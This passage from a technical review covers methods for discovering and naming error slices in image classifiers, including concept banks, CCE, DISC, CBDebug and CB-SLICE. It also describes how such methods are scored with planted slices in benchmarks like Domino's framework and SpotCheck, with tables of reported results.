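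A user can also look at the errors that the list leaves unexplained. If many errors fall outside every slice with a large performance gap, clustering or captioning those errors may reveal an attribute that wasn't on the list. This works for a short list of slices, but with thousands of overlapping slices, nearly every error will belong to one by chance.

### Wrong labels

Labelling errors hardly matter when they are rare and the slice is large, because a few misplaced images won't change the slice's average. Chen and colleagues make this argument about occasional errors, but some attributes produce many errors.

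*When Visual Signals Mislead* (Zhang, Zhan and Wang, August 2026) tests three small vision-language models by asking whether objects have attributes that annotators marked as absent. The table shows how often each model wrongly answered yes.

| Model | Colour (%) | Material (%) | State (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.8 | 15.7 | 25.9 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 31.6 | 19.5 | 25.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.2 | 25.8 | 32.5 |

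The rates vary a lot by word. For Qwen, the rate was 44.4% for "rubber", 41.9% for "paper" and 26.0% for "leather". "Steel" had the highest rate, 45.5%, but most of those objects did look metallic, and the rate fell to 4.5% once Zhang and colleagues removed the faulty annotations. Larger models may well do better, and objects that annotators explicitly marked as lacking an attribute may be harder than average.

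Even so, rates like these can hide a rare slice. Suppose 50 of 1,000 jackets are leather, and a classifier recognises 50% of the leather ones and 80% of the others. Its accuracy on leather jackets is 28.5 points lower than on all jackets. If the labelling model finds every leather jacket but also labels 26% of the others as leather, the "leather" slice has 297 images, of which only 50 are leather. Accuracy on that slice is 75%, less than four points below accuracy on all jackets.

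Missed tags matter more when a method combines several tags. On 100 butterfly pictures, Rezaei and colleagues found that RAM detected 82% of the tags that applied. If it misses tags independently, only about 55% of the images that should get three particular tags will get all three.

Labelling errors can also create slices, because they aren't random. Zhang and colleagues compared each model's answers on the real image with its answers on a blank grey one. False positives correlated strongly with the answers on the real image (rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.84) and only weakly with those on the blank one (0.07 to 0.18), so the errors come from something in the picture. If the model tends to label dark, shiny jackets "leather" and the classifier struggles with dark pictures, "leather" will look like an error slice when the real problem is the lighting.

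Letting the labelling model abstain can reduce the damage, depending on how it is done. Withholding answers on the least reliable words for materials cut Qwen's false positives from 15.7% to 10.2%, but left 14.2% of the questions unanswered. In GH-ESD's tests, adding "not sure" as a third answer scored 0.18, against 0.47 for the graded yes-or-no score. Before trusting a slice, it makes sense to check samples of images with and without the label by hand.

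## Picking a spurious concept from a concept bank and retraining around it

HiBug2 and PRIME get their labels from an outside model, so the labels may have little to do with how the classifier works. A concept bank connects its labels to the classifier itself. It is a fixed list of human-readable concepts, each tied to a direction or a detector in a model's representation. A user can raise or lower "snow" in that representation and see whether the prediction changes.

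### Building the bank

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, built a bank of 170 concepts, including objects (mirror), settings (snow), textures (stripes) and image qualities (blurriness). For each concept, they took 100 images that show it and 100 that don't, and ran them through the classifier up to the layer just before the class scores. They trained a linear support vector machine to separate the two sets of outputs. The vector c perpendicular to the machine's boundary is the concept's direction, usually called a concept activation vector.

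If z is the classifier's representation of a new image, the amount of the concept in it is

d = c · z + φ

where φ is a constant that places the boundary at zero. Suppose c for "snow" is (0.6, 0.8) and φ is −0.5. An image at (1, 1) scores 0.9, so it counts as snowy, and an image at (0.2, 0.1) scores −0.3, so it doesn't. Abid and colleagues tested each boundary on held-out images and dropped two concepts that it separated with less than 70% accuracy.

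The example images don't have to come from the classifier's training data, but the direction can also encode anything that often appears with the concept in them. In *Discover and Cure*, Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) noticed that photographs of trees in a standard collection of concept images often include people, such as hikers. They therefore used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate 200 images for each of 224 concepts, though those images may have their own biases.

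Text can replace the example images if the classifier runs on CLIP embeddings. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) used CLIP's embedding of a word such as "stripes" as the concept's direction, and took the words from ConceptNet, a database of everyday relations such as "a cat has whiskers". Using text avoids collecting images, but CLIP is less reliable on specialised concepts such as the "blue-whitish veil" that dermatologists look for in melanomas.

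### The smallest change that corrects a mistake

Suppose every dog in the training set stood in snow, and the classifier now calls a dog on a lawn a cat. Conceptual counterfactual explanations (CCE), the method that Abid and colleagues introduced, search for a few concepts to add or remove so that the answer becomes "dog". The search minimises

L(y, t(z + Σᵢ wᵢ c̃ᵢ)) + α Σᵢ |wᵢ| + β ‖w‖, with each wᵢ between a lower and an upper bound

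Here t is the last part of the network, which turns a representation into class scores, and L is the loss for the correct label y. Each wᵢ is the amount of concept i to add, or to remove if negative. The directions c̃ᵢ are scaled so that a weight of 1 adds as much of the concept as its strongest example contains. The α term pushes most weights to zero, so the result is a short list of concepts, though not always the shortest possible.

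The bounds rule out unrealistic changes. The algorithm can't add snow to a picture that already has it, remove snow from a picture without any, or add more snow than the strongest example shows. If the training dogs were all in water or on beds, and the classifier misclassifies a dog in water, the bounds exclude "water" as the explanation and leave "bed".

For the dog on the lawn, the highest weight should go to "snow", the cue itself. A captioner would more likely describe the lawn.

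Abid and colleagues tested this on 20 classifiers of five animals. In each one, all the training images of one animal shared an object or setting, such as dogs with snow. They ran CCE on 50 misclassified images of that animal without the shared concept and checked whether the concept was among CCE's top three concepts.

| Method | Planted concept in the top three (%) |
|---|---|
| CCE | 95 |
| CCE, testing one concept at a time | 91 |
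| CoCoX, an earlier counterfactual method | 73 |
| Random choice | 2 |

Searching over all the concepts together adds less than the table suggests, because nearly all of its four-point lead comes from one classifier, trained on dogs with chairs, where it scored 98% against 36%. CoCoX had no public implementation, so Abid and colleagues wrote their own version, which may not match the original.

They also ran CCE on a control classifier trained without the planted correlations. In 17 of the 20 cases, the concept never reached the top three. But "water" reached the top three for 66% of the control's mistakes on birds, and "horse" for 50% of its mistakes on dogs. In those two cases, finding the concept in the top three would be weak evidence of a correlation in the new training data.

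These correlations were perfect, which is rare in practice. When Abid and colleagues weakened them, CCE still identified the concept in most cases once about 20% of the class's training images contained it.

They then tried CCE on a classifier of skin conditions. For one type of dermatitis, the training set had 259 images of the lightest skin tones and only 24 of the darkest. The classifier got 24 test images of dark skin wrong, and for 23 of them "dark skin type" was among the three concepts with the most negative weights, which fits the imbalance. Other explanations, such as "water" or "ashcan", made no sense, probably because those directions resemble some skin texture.

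CCE changes the network's representation of an image rather than the image itself. If the direction for "snow" also captures bright backgrounds, adding it could correct the network's answer even if snow played no part in the mistake. Editing the image is a stricter test but takes more work. CCE runs in under 0.3 seconds per image on one processor, and it requires access to the network's internals but no training data.

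### DISC: concepts whose influence is unstable

While CCE explains mistakes after training, DISC (Discover and Cure) looks for spurious concepts during training and tries to break their link with the class. Wu and colleagues assume that a real feature of cats influences the classifier to a similar degree in all groups of cat pictures, while a spurious concept such as "bed" matters only in some.

DISC begins with an ordinary trained network and clusters the images within each class, using the network's representations and predictions. It combines one cluster from each class into an "environment", and reshuffles the combinations every epoch (one pass through the training data). For each environment j, it calculates Mⱼ, the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights of the final layer. The product of a concept's direction vᵢ and Mⱼ measures how strongly that environment ties the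 concept to each class. The concept's sensitivity is the variance of this number across environments:

Sᵢ = Varⱼ[(vᵢ · Mⱼᵀ) for class y′ᵢ]

where y′ᵢ is the class with the highest total for that concept. Suppose the numbers for "bed" and cats are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 in three environments, and those for "fur" are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. The variances are 0.127 and 0.002, so DISC treats "bed" as the more spurious of the two.

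Variance is an imperfect sign of spuriousness. If every cat in the data is on a bed, the influence of "bed" may not vary, and Wu and colleagues accept that no method could then separate "bed" from "cat". A real feature can also vary. Webbed feet, for example, are a good sign of a waterbird, but they are hidden when the bird is swimming.

To weaken the correlation, DISC blends images of the concept into pictures of the other classes. If "forest" goes with landbirds, it adds forests to waterbirds:

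X′ = λX + (1 − λ)X_concept, Y′ = Y

The label stays the same, and the network trains on the usual classification loss for the blended images, ℓ(f(X′), Y). DISC draws λ at random with an average of 0.5 and chooses concepts in proportion to their sensitivity. If a class's concepts had sensitivities of 0.06 for "bamboo", 0.03 for "forest" and 0.01 for "flowerpot", 60% of the blended images would contain bamboo. DISC recalculates the sensitivities every epoch because suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another.

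These results are from 2023. MetaShift shows cats with sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes, but its test set shows both animals with shelves. FMoW contains satellite images from different continents, and ISIC contains skin lesions. The figures are worst-group accuracy, except for ISIC, where they are AUROC.

| Dataset | Ordinary training (%) | Best other method (%) | DISC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
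| MetaShift | 62.1 | 66.0 | 73.5 |
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 90.6 | 88.7 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 35.7 | 36.1 |
| ISIC | 36.4 | 45.5 | 55.1 |

DISC's gain is clearest on MetaShift. On FMoW, its lead over the next-best method is smaller than the variation between runs. The ISIC test set reverses the correlations found in training, so ordinary training scores well below the 50% expected from guessing. DISC's gain there is large, but it still scores only a little better than guessing.

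On Waterbirds, Wu and colleagues also gave extra weight to the minority groups, which requires knowing the backgrounds in advance. Extra weight alone scored 76.2%. When they blended in random concepts instead of choosing them by sensitivity, the score was 85.9%, within three points of the full method. So choosing the right concept contributed little on this dataset, where the bank held only colours, textures and natural scenes. It contributed more on MetaShift, where random concepts scored 64.5% and chosen ones 72.6%.

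### Removing a concept from the model

A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of concepts from the image and then predicts the class from those concepts, so a user can delete a spurious concept directly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues showed how to turn an existing network into such a model by projecting each image's embedding onto the directions in a concept bank and training a linear layer on the results.

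Deletion was tested on ten tasks in which the surroundings of one class changed between training and testing. For example, tables appeared with dogs in training but not in testing. Setting the weight of the spurious concept to zero raised accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, and scaling up the class's remaining weights to compensate raised it to 75.0%. Fine-tuning on images like those in the test set gave 85.9%, so deletion with rescaling achieved almost half of the gain from fine-tuning without new images.

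People can pick concepts to remove without knowing which one is spurious. Thirty volunteers saw the ten most heavily weighted concepts for a class and removed those that seemed irrelevant, taking about 34 seconds per task. Average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, whereas removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%.

Later work has found that deleting spurious concepts can lower worst-group accuracy. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, had six people remove background concepts from a small bottleneck model trained on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy fell from 25.8% to 13.9%, probably because the model had learned too little about the birds to classify them without the backgrounds. Ordinary retraining raised it to 33.2%, but "water" and "bamboo" replaced the removed background concepts.

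Their own method, CBDebug, keeps the scores of the removed concepts and uses them to reweight the training images. It makes a copy of the dataset with the class labels shuffled, which breaks any link between concept and class, and trains a second classifier to tell the real pairs of concept scores and labels from the shuffled ones. Each image gets the weight

u = η / (1 − η)

where η is the estimated probability that its pair comes from the shuffled copy. If the concept scores identified the Waterbirds backgrounds perfectly, a waterbird on land would get a weight of about 14.7 and a waterbird on water about 0.27. CBDebug then blends in concept images as DISC does, mainly for images with low weights.

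With this method, worst-group accuracy reached 51.9%. Reweighting alone gave 55.6%, while blending alone gave 25.9%, almost exactly the model's starting accuracy. Enouen and Galhotra froze the CLIP network and retrained only the final layer here, so blending may help more when the whole network can change, as in DISC. Results also varied by about 15 points between sessions. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the benefit can come from knowing which images break the correlation, and a mined keyword could also identify them.

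### CB-SLICE: changing a concept to find the source of errors

*CB-SLICE* uses a bottleneck model to find error slices. The model converts each concept's predicted probability to yes or no before predicting the class, so a wrong answer must come either from a wrong concept prediction or from the layer that combines the concepts.

To find the concepts behind the errors, the method takes each misclassified image and switches one concept on or off at a time. The score for concept i is

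Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · D(ŷ with i off ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ · D(ŷ with i on ‖ ŷ)

where ĉᵢ is the predicted probability of the concept and ŷ the original class probabilities. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ.

Suppose the model assigns a gull image a probability of 0.8 for "forest" and 0.7 for "landbird". Switching "forest" on changes nothing, because the model already treats it as present. Switching it off lowers "landbird" to 0.1, a divergence of 0.79. The score is (1 − 0.8) × 0.79, or about 0.16. If the probability of "forest" had been 0.99, the score would have been only 0.008, even though "forest" affected the prediction just as much. The score therefore favours concepts predicted with low confidence, and may miss those predicted wrongly with high confidence.

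The method averages the scores within each class, keeps the top ten concepts, and clusters the misclassified images by their predictions for those concepts. Two extra loss terms favor clusters whose images share both their true concepts and their predicted ones. To find the keywords, the method again switches concepts on and off, this time measuring how much the image's probability of belonging to the cluster changes.

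The table shows precision at 10 on known slices for bottleneck models whose two parts were trained together. The task in MNIST-Sum is to add two handwritten digits. One planted slice is based on colour and another on rarity.

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| CelebA | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| MetaShift | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| MNIST-Sum | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

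Part of CB-SLICE's lead comes from clustering only the misclassified images, as *CB-SLICE* acknowledges. Bias-conflicting images make up about 5% of its Waterbirds validation set but, going by the reported accuracies, roughly half of the model's errors. A random sample of errors would therefore contain far more of them than a random sample of all images. Domino was also limited to four groups on Waterbirds, far fewer than its default, while CB-SLICE had ten.

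### Names from inside and outside the model

*CB-SLICE* argues more broadly against names from captioners and other outside models. Such a name describes the pictures but has no connection to how the classifier reached its answer, so it may be wrong or reflect the outside model's biases. For one slice of misclassified women, B2T returned "native" and Domino returned "man".

The best examples in *CB-SLICE* are errors that no captioner could explain. In one MNIST-Sum slice, the model misclassifies a 3 on the right as a 2 and outputs 5 instead of 6. A caption would only describe two 3s. In another slice, the model classifies both digits correctly but still outputs the wrong sum, because the combination was rare in training. The first slice needs more varied pictures of 3s, while the second needs more examples of the rare pair.

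In the more surprising Waterbirds example, the top keywords for some landbirds on water include "medium size", which the model has predicted wrongly. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds, so this mistake pushes the prediction towards "waterbird". The model gets about 80% of landbirds on water right, which suggests that the background alone doesn't explain the errors.

But the background could still be the cause, because the part of the model that detects "medium size" may respond to water. Most of the medium-sized birds it learned from were on water. A bottleneck makes the class depend on the concept predictions, but it doesn't guarantee that each prediction depends on the concept it is named after. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) describes a similar problem in earlier work, where a bottleneck classifier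 built on CLIP's concept scores appeared to use irrelevant concepts.

The evidence that the keywords are faithful also consists of examples rather than a score. The keywords are the concepts that most affect cluster membership, which may not be the ones that most affect the class. A direct test would correct "medium size" for every image in the slice and count how many predictions become right.

An outside model can name slices for any classifier, whereas CB-SLICE needs a bottleneck model and concept labels. For Waterbirds, it used 112 labelled bird features and four backgrounds. For MetaShift, CLIP, an outside model, supplied the labels. Converting an existing network into a bottleneck model avoids training from scratch but can reduce accuracy. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on a 100-class task fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with a bank of 170 concepts. Adding a second path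 around the bottleneck restored most of the lost accuracy, but that path has no named concepts.

A bottleneck trained for diagnosis may also make different mistakes from the classifier that a developer wants to understand. These are accuracies on three of the known slices in *CB-SLICE*:

| Slice | Plain network (%) | Bottleneck model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 75.0 | 63.6 |
| Blond men | 95.6 | 69.8 |
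| Cats outdoors | 68.0 | 38.0 |

The plain network has little trouble with blond men, so explaining the bottleneck model's errors on them reveals little about the plain network. CB-SLICE gives more detailed explanations than a captioner can for someone who plans to use the bottleneck model. For any other classifier, a captioner's word that has been checked against that classifier's predictions is better evidence than a faithful explanation of a different model.

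### When the true attribute is missing from the bank

All these methods choose from a fixed list, and none of them gives a warning when the right concept isn't on it. Abid and colleagues repeated their experiments with the planted concept deleted from the bank. These are some of the top five concepts that CCE returned instead:

| Training images | Deleted concept | Concepts returned |
|---|---|---|
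| Dogs with beds | bed | sofa, bedclothes, headboard |
| Dogs with snow | snow | mountain, car, minibike |
| Bears with chairs | chair | food, candlestick, plate |
| Elephants with buildings | building | horse, cow, pedestal |

A person could guess "bed" from the first list but could hardly guess "building" from the last. Someone who trusted the last list might collect pictures of elephants without horses.

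A missing concept harms retraining less, because a related concept can partly substitute for it. When Wu and colleagues removed "bamboo" and "forest" from the bank, DISC selected "canopy", "ground" and "plant", and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by only 0.9 points. This small drop is weaker evidence of substitution than it seems, since even random concepts lowered accuracy by less than three points. On the skin lesions, where the bank had no "ruler", DISC selected "stripes", which look like a ruler's markings.

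If a bottleneck model is trained without background labels, water can affect the class only by distorting other concepts, such as the bird's size. The keywords would then name the distorted concept but not the water. *CB-SLICE* lists incomplete and noisy concept labels among its limitations.

Taking the concepts from the representation instead of writing a list can reduce the gaps. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings, which rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. A multimodal language model then names each direction from the images that score highest on it. This can turn up a concept that nobody thought to list, but the name again comes from an outside model and is based on a handful of images.

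## Scoring methods on slices planted in advance

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary classifier's error slices to compare a method's output with, so researchers plant slices in advance. They choose a class and an attribute, alter the training data so that a model should fail on images that combine them, train the model, and check whether the method finds the slice. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds this way, but it contains only two slices, so a method can do well on it by luck.

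### How Domino's framework plants a slice

Eyuboglu and colleagues automated the planting so that they could test Domino on many slices. They began with collections that already had detailed labels, such as ImageNet, whose classes form a hierarchy, and CelebA, which has 40 attributes for each face. One label became the class to predict and another defined the slice. They then altered the data in one of three ways:

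1. To make a slice rare, they cut one subclass down to between 1% and 10% of its class.
2. To create a correlation, they removed images until the attribute and the class had a chosen correlation, between 0.2 and 0.8.
3. To create wrong labels, they gave each image in a subclass a 1% to 30% chance of a false label.

Suppose the task is to recognise birds, the attribute is sky, and in a dataset of 1,000 pictures, 500 show a bird and 500 show sky. With no correlation, 250 pictures would show both. A correlation of 0.6 requires 400 (250 + 0.6 × 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5). That leaves 100 pictures of birds without sky and 100 of sky without birds, and these 200 pictures form the slice.

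For each dataset, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a new network and kept the result only if accuracy was at least ten points lower on the slice than elsewhere. This gave 1,235 settings: 984 with photographs, 221 with chest X-rays and 30 with recordings of brain activity. Correlation slices make up 706 of the settings, so an overall average mostly reflects that type.

A trained network may also fail on groups that nobody planted. If Domino returns blurry pictures and the network does fail on them, the scoring still counts this as a miss. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore added simulated models, which draw their predictions at random instead of computing them from the images. On photographs, a simulated model gets about 40% of the slice right and 75% of everything else. Its errors outside the slice follow no pattern, so there is probably no other slice to find.

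### Finding the group and naming it

Eyuboglu and colleagues scored finding a group separately from naming it. For finding, they used the precision at 10 of the returned group that best matched the planted slice.

Even random groups score well above zero because only the best match counts. If 20% of the test images belong to the slice and a method returns five random groups, the best of them will have about 3.5 slice images in its top ten on average. In the simulated settings, Domino's algorithm still scored about 0.34 with embeddings from a network with random weights, compared with 0.57 with CLIP's embeddings.

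The simulated models also affected which embedding looked best. CLIP beat BiT, a network trained on images without text, by nine points with simulated models, but the two did equally well with trained networks. Both were nearly 15 points better than the classifier's own internal representation, although that gap was much smaller on correlation slices.

In these 2022 tests, Domino identified 36% of the 1,235 slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. A slice counted as identified if Domino's precision on it passed a set threshold.

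For naming, a word counted as right if it was the slice's exact name or a synonym in WordNet. These are the results on photographs:

| Type of slice | Right name first (%) | Right name in the top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 34.7 | 57.4 |
| Correlation | 41.0 | 55.4 |
| Wrong labels | 39.0 | 48.7 |

The top-ten figures overstate how useful the methods are, because a user who sees ten words doesn't know which one is right and has to test them all.

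A correct name also doesn't mean that Domino found the right images. The right name came first in 41% of the 520 correlation settings with photographs, but only 45 settings, or about 9%, had both the right name in the top five and more than 80% of the group's top 25 images in the slice. This may be because the name covers only the attribute. A group of sky pictures would get the name "sky" even if half of them were outside the slice because they showed birds that the classifier recognised.

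Domino also did worse than a simple baseline on correlation slices. The baseline groups images by each combination of true and predicted label, as in a confusion matrix, without using the content of the images.

This works because a classifier's errors can be concentrated in the slice. Suppose 80% of 1,000 waterbirds are on water, and the classifier gets 95% of these right but only half of those on land. It then makes 40 errors on water and 100 on land, so 71% of the misclassified waterbirds are in the land slice. Rare slices are harder because they may contain only a small share of the errors. If 50 of the 1,000 waterbirds are pelicans, and the classifier gets half the pelicans and 90% of the other birds right, only 25 of its 120 errors are pelicans. On rare and wrong-label slices in photographs, Domino's algorithm averaged 0.64, about twice the score of the next-best method.

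A user who suspects a strong correlation should therefore start with the confusion matrix. The matrix doesn't describe the errors in words, but a captioner can describe the misclassified images, which is essentially how B2T works.

### Several slices at once

Domino's framework plants one slice per model, whereas a real classifier probably has several. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces SpotCheck, a framework that varies the number and kind of slices. It generates simple pictures of coloured shapes, and the classifier predicts whether each picture contains a square. Each slice combines five to seven features, such as the size of the square, the texture of a circle and the colour of the background.

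SpotCheck plants a slice by giving every training picture in it the wrong label. The resulting networks were about 99% accurate outside the planted slices and close to 0% inside them. Plumb and colleagues therefore knew every slice and could also count false alarms, which is impossible when a model may have unknown failures.

One scoring method is stricter than precision at 10. A returned group matches a planted slice if at least 80% of the group's images come from that slice. The slice counts as found only if the matching groups together contain at least 80% of its images. If a model fails on all zebras, the group "zebras with people" matches the slice but may not cover enough of it. Also returning "zebras without people" would cover the rest, so the slice would count as found.

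Plumb and colleagues also introduced PlaneSpot. It compresses the classifier's representation of each image in a class to two numbers, adds the classifier's confidence as a third, and clusters the results with a Gaussian mixture. It then ranks the groups by error rate times number of errors. A group with 20 errors in 40 images scores 10 and ranks above one with 8 errors in 10 images, which scores 6.4.

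The table also includes Spotlight, which looks for dense regions where the classifier's loss is high, and Barlow, which fits a decision tree to the features of a specially trained network. The last column comes from a version of the test that used MS-COCO photographs, with planted slices such as "zebras" and "elephants with people".

| Method | Slices found, shapes (%) | False alarms, shapes (%) | Slices found, photographs (%) |
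|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88 | 2 | 48 |
| Spotlight | 79 | 9 | 14 |
| Domino | 64 | 7 | 38 |
| Barlow | 43 | 3 | 9 |

The scores on photographs are much lower, even though Plumb and colleagues relaxed both thresholds from 80% to 50%. Planting is also less reliable with photographs. Only 65 of 90 networks learned all the failures that the wrong labels were meant to cause, and the rest had to be left out of the scores.

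All four methods found a smaller share of the slices when a model had more of them. Many of the failures came from merging two planted slices into one group. All except Spotlight also did worse on narrower slices, and all four had trouble when a slice depended on the square's position in the picture.

Even these scores may be higher than a user would get with a new classifier. Plumb and colleagues tuned each method on 20 extra sets of shapes with known answers, which a user would not have, and performance often changed a lot with the settings.

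### Scores since 2022

Later methods have improved on Domino's scores. Yu and colleagues reran 886 publicly available settings from Domino's framework with four methods, including their own MCSD, which uses the nearest-neighbour measure of compactness. These are the values of precision at 10:

| Method | Rare (%) | Correlation (%) | Wrong labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 61.1 | 47.4 | 60.6 |
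| Domino | 52.5 | 36.2 | 51.7 |
| Spotlight | 28.7 | 32.3 | 43.2 |
| PlaneSpot | 18.1 | 26.1 | 29.4 |

PlaneSpot, the best method on SpotCheck, is the worst here, probably because the two frameworks plant slices differently. If a network has learned to get every picture in a slice wrong, it must represent those pictures differently from the rest, so a method that uses its representation can find them easily. But a network trained on too few examples of a subclass may not separate that subclass from the others at all.

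*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) introduces InfEmbed, which groups test images by how training images affect the model's loss on them. An influence function estimates how much the loss on a test image would change if the model were retrained without a given training image. InfEmbed compresses these influences into 100 numbers per test image, then clusters the images with k-means, which assigns each one to the nearest cluster centre.

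On photographs, InfEmbed scored 0.65 on rare slices, 0.55 on correlation slices and 0.67 on wrong labels, compared with 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60 for Domino. These Domino scores differ from those of Yu and colleagues by 0.08 to 0.12, although the settings come from the same framework. That difference is about as large as MCSD's lead over Domino, which is 0.09 to 0.11, so comparing scores across papers is unreliable.

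InfEmbed can identify the training images that most increased a slice's loss, but it doesn't name the slice, so a person still has to look at those images and work out what they share. Wang and colleagues tested it on a bone-age dataset by adding a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray of one age group and leaving the test images unchanged. In each case, the worst slice contained test images from that age group, and around 80% of the training images that most increased its loss had the planted mark.

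*CB-SLICE* (May 2026) has the most recent comparison, which also covers ordinary networks, although the CB-SLICE method can't run on them. GEORGE, an older method, clusters the classifier's representation within each class.

| Dataset | Domino | HiBug2 | GEORGE | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| CelebA | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| MetaShift | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
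| MNIST-Sum | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Domino is still competitive on ordinary classifiers, although the differences between the top three methods on CelebA and MNIST-Sum are no larger than the noise.

Domino's 0.53 on Waterbirds is far below the 1.0 that Yenamandra and colleagues reported. The set-ups differ in several ways, but the main reason is probably the number of bias-conflicting images. The earlier comparison used the official test set, which has 642 waterbirds on land. *CB-SLICE* kept the 95% pairing from the training set, which makes such images rare.

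*CB-SLICE* measures the planted slice's share of the whole returned group as well as of the top ten images. On Waterbirds, Domino scored 0.05 for the whole group with an ordinary network. About 5% of the birds in each class break the pairing, so a random selection from one class would score about the same. About half of Domino's top ten images would show a recognisable pattern, but retraining on the whole group would be little better than retraining on random birds.

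All of these comparisons score only the groups, not their names. *CB-SLICE* shows examples of its keywords next to those of Domino and B2T but gives no naming accuracy, so Domino's 2022 figures are still more informative about naming planted slices.

### Planted biases in chest X-rays

X-rays usually come with a written report and metadata, such as the direction the machine took the picture from. The February 2026 study *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* tests whether adding these to the image helps Domino's algorithm.

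It plants three biases. A classifier for collapsed lungs learned from data in which tubes and other devices went with the absence of a collapsed lung (a correlation of 0.7). A classifier for enlarged hearts saw very few positive cases from the side, just 2% of the total. In the third case, 30% of the positive frontal X-rays had the wrong label. Each test used 100 rounds of resampling, with 1,000 training and 300 test images per round. The table gives the average precision at 10:

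| Information used | Correlation | Rare | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Image, report and metadata | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Report and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| All errors, without grouping | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Using all three sources was no better than using the image alone for the correlation, and much worse for wrong labels. The 0.91 for metadata is less impressive than it looks, because the metadata records the viewing direction, which is the planted attribute. Metadata would be far less useful for an attribute that nobody recorded.

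The last row gives the share of all misclassified images that have the planted attribute. For wrong labels, this share matches the image-based method's precision, so grouping the images did not improve precision. The test sets contain 20% slice images and the method returns up to five groups, so random groups would score about 0.35 by the earlier calculation.

To name a group, the method looks for words that are more prominent in the reports and metadata of its misclassified images than in those of correctly classified images from the same class. It found "tube" and "line" for the devices, "lateral" for the side views, and "portable" for the frontal views with wrong labels. "Portable" describes the frontal views only indirectly, but a radiologist could work out the attribute because portable machines take frontal X-rays. Without grouping, the top word was "normal", which is unhelpful.

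### What planted slices leave out

A planted attribute has to be in the dataset's labels, so it nearly always has a short name, but real failures may not have one. Yu and colleagues argue that scoring against existing labels overlooks failures that those labels don't describe. In their results, MCSD returned a slice of women in vintage, twentieth-century styles among CelebA faces without blond hair. The classifier was 75.7% accurate on this slice, compared with 98.2% on the whole class. None of CelebA's 40 attributes records period style, so nobody could have planted this slice from the labels.

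Some errors share a cause but no visible attribute. On ImageNet, InfEmbed grouped vine snakes with analogue clocks. The training images that did the most harm all contained clock hands, which look rather like thin snakes. A benchmark that requires every slice to have one describable attribute would count this group as incoherent, even though the group would help a developer more than many correctly named ones.

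Discoveries like these count as misses when they fall outside the planted slice. Simulated models and the corrected predictions in GESD, the benchmark from *GH-ESD*, avoid this problem, but both make the test less like a real audit, where a method has to find a slice among many unrelated errors. *CB-SLICE* keeps the unplanned slices but judges them only by eye.

A language model may also have learned the slices in the standard datasets during training. Papers have discussed the backgrounds in Waterbirds and the blond men in CelebA since 2019, and recent models were very likely trained on some of them. A model asked what might confuse a waterbird classifier could therefore answer "land backgrounds" without using the images. A simple check would be to paste the birds onto car parks and deserts, because a model that still answered "forest" would be repeating what it learned in training. Domino's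 hundreds of automatically generated slices are less exposed to this problem, since few papers discuss any of them individually.

Scoring also requires deciding whether a name is right. Matching words against WordNet is repeatable but too strict, and would reject "portable" for a frontal X-ray. Benchmarks with free-text answers, such as VisDiffBench and RadDiffBench, need a more flexible judge, such as GPT-4. But a judge that compares phrases can't tell whether they describe the same images. If a model fails on elephants with people, "elephants" seems half right even though the model may do well on most elephants. Plumb and colleagues propose collecting new images that fit the description and measuring the model's accuracy on them, which requires no such judge.

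## Checking that the model does worse on the whole named group

A user can check whether a name marks an error slice by measuring the model's accuracy on new images that fit the name. This also works for a classifier whose error slices nobody planted. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Nari Johnson and colleagues tried this on 180 descriptions, and only about half of those they could check marked an error slice.

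### What people concluded from 60 sets of errors

Johnson and colleagues trained a small network to recognise objects in COCO photographs and picked five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot, and four random sets of images in which the network had missed the object.

Fifteen students with some training in machine learning each saw 12 of these 60 sets, with three students assigned to each set. They did not know which method had produced the sets. For each set, they looked at 20 pictures, with the errors outlined in red, and described one group on which they thought the model did badly.

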